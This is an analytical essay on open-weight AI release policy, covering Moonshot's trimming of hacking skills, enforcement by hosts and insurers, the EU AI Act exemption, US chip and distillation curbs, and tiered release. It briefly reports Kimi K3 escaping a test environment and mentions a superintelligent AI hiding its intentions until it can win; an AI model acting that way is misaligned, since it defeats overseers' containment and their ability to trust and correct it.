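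Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of tasks and the released one 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, so removing the material prevented about a sixth of the increase. Most of the improvement apparently came from skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

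The cut was still large enough to change the model's rank. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, fewer than the uncut Kimi would have solved but more than the released version did. So, at least by this measure, anyone looking for a free model to exploit software flaws gained little from the release. Programmers got a model that, by Moonshot's figures, nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. A limit based on perplexity might not have made this distinction, because the two versions could predict ordinary text about equally well.

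Moonshot gave up much less through its restraint than it would have by withholding the weights. It kept the users, attention and hosting fees, and lost mainly some appeal to security researchers. This makes similar restraint more plausible at Nvidia or Amazon, which could also remove a dangerous skill without losing much demand for computing. But "absolute frontier" is a lenient standard if it includes closed models, because Moonshot could then release a model with any hacking skill that a closed model already has.

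The decision isn't clear evidence of a norm either. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test environment. A week before the announcement, the Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI tools that write malware or find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have wanted to look responsible, or to prepare for rules it expected. If so, government pressure worked before any government had imposed a penalty, as deterrence has to in this case.

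### Who could enforce a norm

Most customers would be poor enforcers of a release norm because they benefit from free models. A company that cuts its costs by running Kimi K3 has no reason to punish Moonshot for publishing it. Banks and hospitals have mixed interests, since they rent cloud computing and also suffer cyberattacks. If several large ones made careful release practices a condition of their contracts, a cloud firm that released weights carelessly would risk existing revenue for uncertain extra demand. A chip company would be harder to pressure this way, because most banks and hospitals rent its chips through someone else.

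Hosting companies are best placed to enforce a release norm, because most users reach very large models through them. If they announced that they would host only safety-tested models, a developer that skipped the tests would lose customers from the first day. An organised attacker could still download the weights and rent a server, so the policy would discourage untested releases mainly by making them less profitable.

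Many of the companies that would have to refuse to serve or distribute a model signed the July letter, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, Together AI and Hugging Face. They could agree to refuse without contradicting the letter, which opposes premature restrictions and praises rigorous evaluation. Their incentives are the greater obstacle. Seven companies were offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter within days of its release, and if six had refused, the seventh would have had all that business. Hugging Face could refuse to distribute a model's files, but Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face and may gain more than anyone from free models.

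Insurance could solve the problem of timing, because an insurer would want its premium before the release. In the earlier example, the chip seller faced a 2% chance of having to pay $50 billion, so the premium would be at least $1 billion. The insurer would also have a reason to test the model first. But firms buy this insurance only if they expect courts to hold them responsible, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability alone can't ensure safety. A startup worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so it has little reason to insure against a $50 billion claim. Tracing an attack to one downloaded model would also be difficult.

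Governments that buy chips and cloud services can set conditions in advance and threaten a complement seller's main business rather than its free model. Suppose a cloud firm earns $3 billion a year from government contracts and expects $0.6 billion from a release. If it believed that skipping the required tests carried a one-in-four chance of losing a year's contracts, the expected loss of $0.75 billion would be enough to deter it. This threat would not deter a startup with no government customers, and an American agency has little to withhold from Moonshot or Z.ai. Influencing those firms would require binding law or an agreement with Beijing.

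## Designing policy for open weights

Governments can change what a firm gains or loses from a release, make strong models harder to train, or reduce the harm that a published model can do. The table sorts the main policy instruments by the part of the release payoff they affect. As before, S is the gain from weakening rivals or depending on them less, C is the cost of the release, P is expected penalties, and H is harm to others.

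| Instrument | What it changes | Who escapes it | Lost benefits and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and fines | Raises P | Firms with few assets, firms abroad | Firms may also hold back safe models |
| Required testing before release | Raises C, and P for a firm that skips the tests | Developers outside the country | Delays, fewer models from small developers |
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Whether a firm can train the model | Firms with domestic or stockpiled chips | Lost chip sales, later or weaker free models |
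| Rules on distillation | Raises C for firms that learn from a rival's model | Firms that hide their accounts or learn from open models | Harder research, fewer cheap small models |
| Subsidies for open models | Lowers C, can raise S | Firms that don't need the money | Public money, faster spread of the model's capabilities |
| Better defences | Lowers H | No developer has to comply | Money and time, but no lost releases |

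Liability makes a firm pay for some of the harm after an attack, while a fine punishes it for breaking a rule even if nobody is hurt. Both work only on firms that have something to lose and that a court can reach. Unpredictable liability can also stop harmless releases. For example, a university may keep its small model private because it can't tell how a court would treat the release.

Required testing lets a regulator act before a release, while it still can. Suppose the tests cost $5 million and take two months. That cost would hardly matter to the chip seller in the earlier worked example, which has $7.6 billion to gain. But a laboratory that expects to lead other open models for only three months would lose most of the attention it hoped to win by publishing.

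A subsidy lowers the firm's cost, and a shared public model can also spare companies from depending on a rival. Subsidies could also discourage dangerous releases. The chip seller gains from publishing only if its model is much better than the free ones, so a good free model that had passed safety tests would give the seller little reason to publish a riskier one. This would work better for biology than for hacking, where useful and dangerous skills overlap.

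Defences such as patching software faster or screening synthetic DNA orders help no matter who publishes the model, even if it is a foreign laboratory that ignores every rule. But they don't change any firm's reasons to publish.

### Where the European exemption stops

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some duties. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to models with public weights and a free and open-source licence, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* adds that their developers don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. They must still meet the copyright and data-summary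 duties, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, according to its *General FAQ*. It can also designate a model below that threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A developer has two weeks to report that a model has crossed the threshold, and may argue that the model poses no such risk. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, so the exemption is of little use to developers of today's frontier models.

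Developers of systemic-risk models must test them against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. None of these duties forbids publishing the weights, but publishing makes it harder to show that the risk of misuse is low, because users can remove the safeguards.

A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists several disqualifying terms, including separate commercial licences for certain uses and limits on the number of users. Optional paid services are allowed if people can use the model freely without them. The revenue gates on Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would therefore probably disqualify those models even if they posed no systemic risk. Nvidia could publish a small model under a permissive licence, earn its money from chips and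 keep the exemption. The rule slightly favours complement sellers over laboratories that want to earn money from the open model itself, though the exemption saves a developer only some paperwork.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the rate of its October 2026 quarter, Nvidia takes in about $463 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $14 billion. A startup with little revenue would face at most €15 million. Turnover includes revenue from the complement, so a fine based on it is a much stronger threat to a complement seller.

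Whether the Commission can use these powers quickly is less clear. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the Commission to verify claims about computing use and test results. Even an order to withdraw an open model would apply only to companies that offer it in the EU.

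### Chips, rented computing and distillation

The newest American rule affects whether a firm can train a strong model at all. Chinese laboratories have rented American chips in data centres outside China. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around limits on chip shipments.

Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to firms headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The rule also covers other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed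 adjusted for numerical precision. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese laboratory can therefore still rent enough computing for research and small models, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. A laboratory could rent enough chips at many unconnected sites to serve customers, but training one large model across them would be awkward. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. At the same time, BIS removed the export classification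 for AI model weights, so the new rule controls chips but not model weights.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If no other developer filled the gap, a 12-month interval would add three months to the average open-weight lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. The 12-month estimate is for the worst case and comes from unnamed sources. Moonshot may also have an interest in how serious the damage looks to investors and governments.

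In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Laboratories that can train on Chinese chips, as Zhipu did with GLM-5, would suffer less from such controls. American chip companies and foreign data centres lose business, and people everywhere may wait longer for good free models. A shortage of computing power can also give a laboratory more reason to publish its weights, as it apparently did with Kimi K3.

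American laboratories are also trying to prevent distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that both the chip rule and tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from the U.S. government and American rivals at once. Because the two measures came together, it is hard to tell how much of the delay each caused.

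If distillation cuts the cost of matching a model from $500 million to $100 million, an effective block on distillation adds $400 million to C. Developers can still spread their requests over many accounts to avoid a block, and nobody can stop them from distilling a model they have downloaded. Blocks may also affect researchers who need many answers to study a closed model, and small firms that want a cheap model for one task.

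### Proposed American bans

A ban on Chinese weights would be a different kind of rule because it would restrict American users. In August, Astral Codex Ten found that nobody would openly lead the campaign against open weights. Parts of the Trump administration were hostile to them because the best open models are Chinese, but had not asked for a full ban. Mozilla reported that the government decided against one.

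Such a ban would deny the companies that obeyed it access to cheap models and, as Anthropic argued, would do nothing about misuse. It would make more sense as a way to keep untrusted models out of sensitive systems.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the precursor traits would cover existing models. The bill would prevent firms from building the most advanced American models, open or closed, so there would be no weights to release. It would also forgo any benefits those models could have brought to medicine or science, and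 it wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories.

The bill had not become law by early December. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That makes some kind of AI law more likely, but President Trump could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

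### When a rule changes a developer's choice

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that rewards openness, as the European exemption does. A developer has a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for one field. A regulator first announces a threshold θ, between 0 and 1, for how open a model must be, and a penalty p for any model below it. The two firms agree on how to divide their revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

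More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt. It costs the developer some of the revenue it could have charged for access, but also improves its reputation and moves the cost of running the model to others. Let α₀ be the model's original performance and α₁ its performance after adaptation. For each unit of final performance, the developer's share of the revenue is δ, its gain in reputation from opening the model is ε, and the running cost is c. A developer that would otherwise stay closed meets the threshold only if

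**p ≥ θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)**

The expression in brackets is the developer's net cost of full openness: lost revenue plus the expense of release, minus the gain in reputation and the saved running costs. If δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15, c = 0.01 and both performance scores are 1, a threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of at least 0.67. Halving the threshold halves the minimum penalty to about 0.34. If the model is five times as good, the minimum penalty at the original threshold rises to 3.35.

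If the penalty is too low, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer may leave the market. A moderate rule can benefit both firms when the model is weak, because the specialist's improvements are worth more than the lost fees. When the model is strong, the same rule can only move money from the developer to the specialist. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest changing the rules as models improve.

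A rule against release would penalize models that are too open, and to work, the penalty would have to exceed what the firm gains by publishing. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a developer with a strong AI model would rarely need deterring, because it earns more by staying closed. But that developer sells no complementary product. A chip seller would gain chip profits as well as reputation, and those profits may be greatest for the strong models that worry regulators most. A fixed fine could therefore stop small releases but leave the largest one profitable.

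Firms may also aim just below a threshold. If a law forbade publishing models that score above 80 on a hacking test, several developers might publish models that score 79, and a little extra training could take any of them over the limit. Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks and competition among developers, so policymakers can use their equation to predict the direction of these effects, but not to set the size of a fine.

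### Releasing models in tiers

A law can allow levels of access between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes allowing more openness as a developer provides more evidence of safety. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it under security rules like those for medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could run experiments in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they use the model without receiving its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these options.

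Government institutes such as the UK's AISI would define the thresholds and tests. Developers would present a safety case, a structured argument that links specific safety claims to evidence. Özcan and colleagues also want specialists in each field to help set the standards. Scientific advisers play a similar role at the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban, helping it keep up with new methods of synthesis.

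A case from 2025 shows why individual companies' judgements aren't enough. Anthropic treated its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to building biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights were public, scored higher on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, but no common standard required anyone to check whether R1 posed that risk too.

The tier for approved researchers is the most fragile part of the plan, because one leak turns it into a full release. If 200 people hold copies and each has a 1% chance of leaking the model in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 87%. In 2023 somebody put Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but they give researchers less freedom to change a model.

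Complement sellers would gain little from the restricted tiers. A few hundred scientists don't buy enough chips to pay for a frontier model, so a chip company would still want full release and would have reason to argue that its model belonged in the lowest-risk tier. Somebody independent of the company therefore has to assign the tier and to choose and pay the testers, who would otherwise depend on the firms whose models they judge.

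### What a restriction would give up

The developer's payoff from releasing weights leaves out the benefits to others as well as the harm. The best-measured benefit is lower prices. At the 87% saving that Nagle and Yue found, a hospital that spends $1 million a year on a closed model could do much of the same work for $130,000. Customers who use only closed models also benefit, because their suppliers have to compete with open ones.

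The wider economic benefit is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission study that put the value of open science to the EU economy at €65–95 billion a year, and another projecting that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income in the long run. Both studies cover much more than AI models. Özcan and colleagues also report that the code-sharing site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

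Open weights also limit how much power a few companies can have over everyone who depends on AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user. A closed provider can raise its price, forbid a use or withdraw the model, which would give it a great deal of control over people's lives if most work came to depend on AI. Released weights can't be recalled, which makes a dangerous release so serious but also protects users if a company or government changes its mind.

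Researchers need the weights to look inside a model, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version or test whether a safeguard survives retraining. Defenders need models that won't refuse to analyse an attack, as Hugging Face found in July. Some organisations can't legally or safely send their data to an outside service.

Many of these benefits don't require the newest model. A company that wants cheap translation and a researcher who studies how language models store facts both lose little if the best open model is a year old. Defenders may lose more, because attackers could be using newer models. A narrow restriction on the most dangerous models, with special access for defenders, would therefore preserve much more of the value of openness than a general ban. But people who fear concentrated power would object that the government and a few companies would decide who counts as a defender.

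### Restrict, adapt or wait

The most direct way for a government to prevent harm from open weights is to restrict models above a danger threshold. Tiered release is one version of this approach. Such restrictions can prevent a disaster that no later law could undo. Their main weakness is that they have to bind every developer able to cross the threshold, and the number of such developers grows as training becomes cheaper. To hold back one capability forever, a country would need to control more and more ordinary computers.

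Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made this objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She proposed using what she calls adaptation buffers, the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. The first developer spends heavily to reach the capability, so others usually can't match it right away. During this time, governments and companies can find out what the new models can do and prepare for everyone to have them. Restrictions can still help by lengthening the buffer, but preparation has to continue.

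Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also emphasise preparation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to improve quickly but think the pace of their effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want to reform institutions to strengthen it.

Institutions may adapt too slowly. Defenders had about 140 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. If organisations fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems each month, about 4% are still vulnerable after 140 days, but if fixing half takes six months, 59% are. Kapoor and colleagues themselves believe that organisations change slowly, which is a reason to worry about the slower case. The problem is harder in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than the whole buffer.

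Scott Alexander doesn't think open weights are safe in the long run, but he prefers to wait for a first serious incident before opposing them. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demand action once a small disaster has happened. Supporters of open weights are powerful and sincere, so opponents who acted now would use up their influence and probably still lose. He thinks they should save that influence for dangers that would give no useful warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

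He expects that criminals would use open weights to steal or destroy billions of dollars' worth of data before anything worse happened, and that governments would respond to this warning. He admits that bioterrorism is more frightening, but most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first improved attack might kill two people instead of one, and he thinks that would be enough to prompt a ban.

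Alexander also raises the best objection to his own argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempt to serve as a warning between the small improvement and the enormous one. If attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and the interval lasts a year, the chance of no attempt is 61%. He replies that AI would also make attempts more common. At three attempts a year, the chance falls to 5%. He adds that hacking would probably alarm governments anyway.

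Alexander's argument for waiting is weaker for open weights than for closed models, because a ban after the first attack would leave every published model in circulation, including the one the attackers used. The attack would be a useful warning only if later models were much more dangerous than those already public. Investigators might also fail to learn which model the attackers had used, or whether they had used one at all. Waiting therefore makes more sense for hacking, where attacks are common and defenders can patch their software, than for a pandemic. Alexander doesn't oppose all earlier action. He accepts otherwise good policies that happen to restrict open weights, if their supporters admit that they do.

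A government could also combine these approaches by preparing for hacking tools to spread, restricting a few biological capabilities and writing a broader emergency law in advance. The law would have to define which incidents would trigger it, since the companies involved would dispute any definition written after an incident.

### The chip seller's choice

The hypothetical chip seller gains $7.6 billion from a release with a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, an expected harm of $10 billion. Only an expected penalty above $7.6 billion would deter the seller.

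If the firm pays only after an attack, the damages must exceed $380 billion to deter release, because the firm has only a 2% chance of paying them. If investigators could trace the attack to the model only half the time, the figure would be $760 billion, which is more than the harm. A fine for publishing without approval can be much smaller because everyone can see the breach. With a 90% chance of paying, about $8.5 billion is enough. If the firm had a turnover of $300 billion, a 3% fine would be $9 billion, and the firm would withhold the weights only if it thought the chance of paying was above 84%.

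If the seller's profit and the expected harm are the only effects of the release, the government would prevent a net loss of $2.4 billion by stopping it. But if users and other firms would gain more than $2.4 billion from the free model, stopping the release does more harm than good.

Now suppose that a foreign laboratory will publish an equal model for the same chips in six months. The seller will then get the extra chip sales without paying for a model. If the seller publishes now, it gains only six months of extra profit, or $4.8 billion, minus the $2 billion cost. An expected penalty above $2.8 billion is enough to make it wait.

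The foreign release makes the seller easier to deter but also makes deterrence less useful. If defenders do nothing during the six-month delay, the 2% risk is only postponed, and the rule has cost the seller $2.8 billion. If they use the time to halve the risk, expected harm falls by $5 billion, which leaves a net benefit of $2.2 billion after the seller's loss, minus whatever users lose by waiting. Just to offset the seller's loss, defenders would have to reduce the risk from 2% to below 1.44%.

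Chip limits could extend the delay. If they held back the foreign model for a full year, the defenders would have twice as long to prepare, but the seller would again have $7.6 billion to gain by publishing first. The government would then be back to needing the full penalty, and the chip limits would have made the domestic firm harder to restrain.
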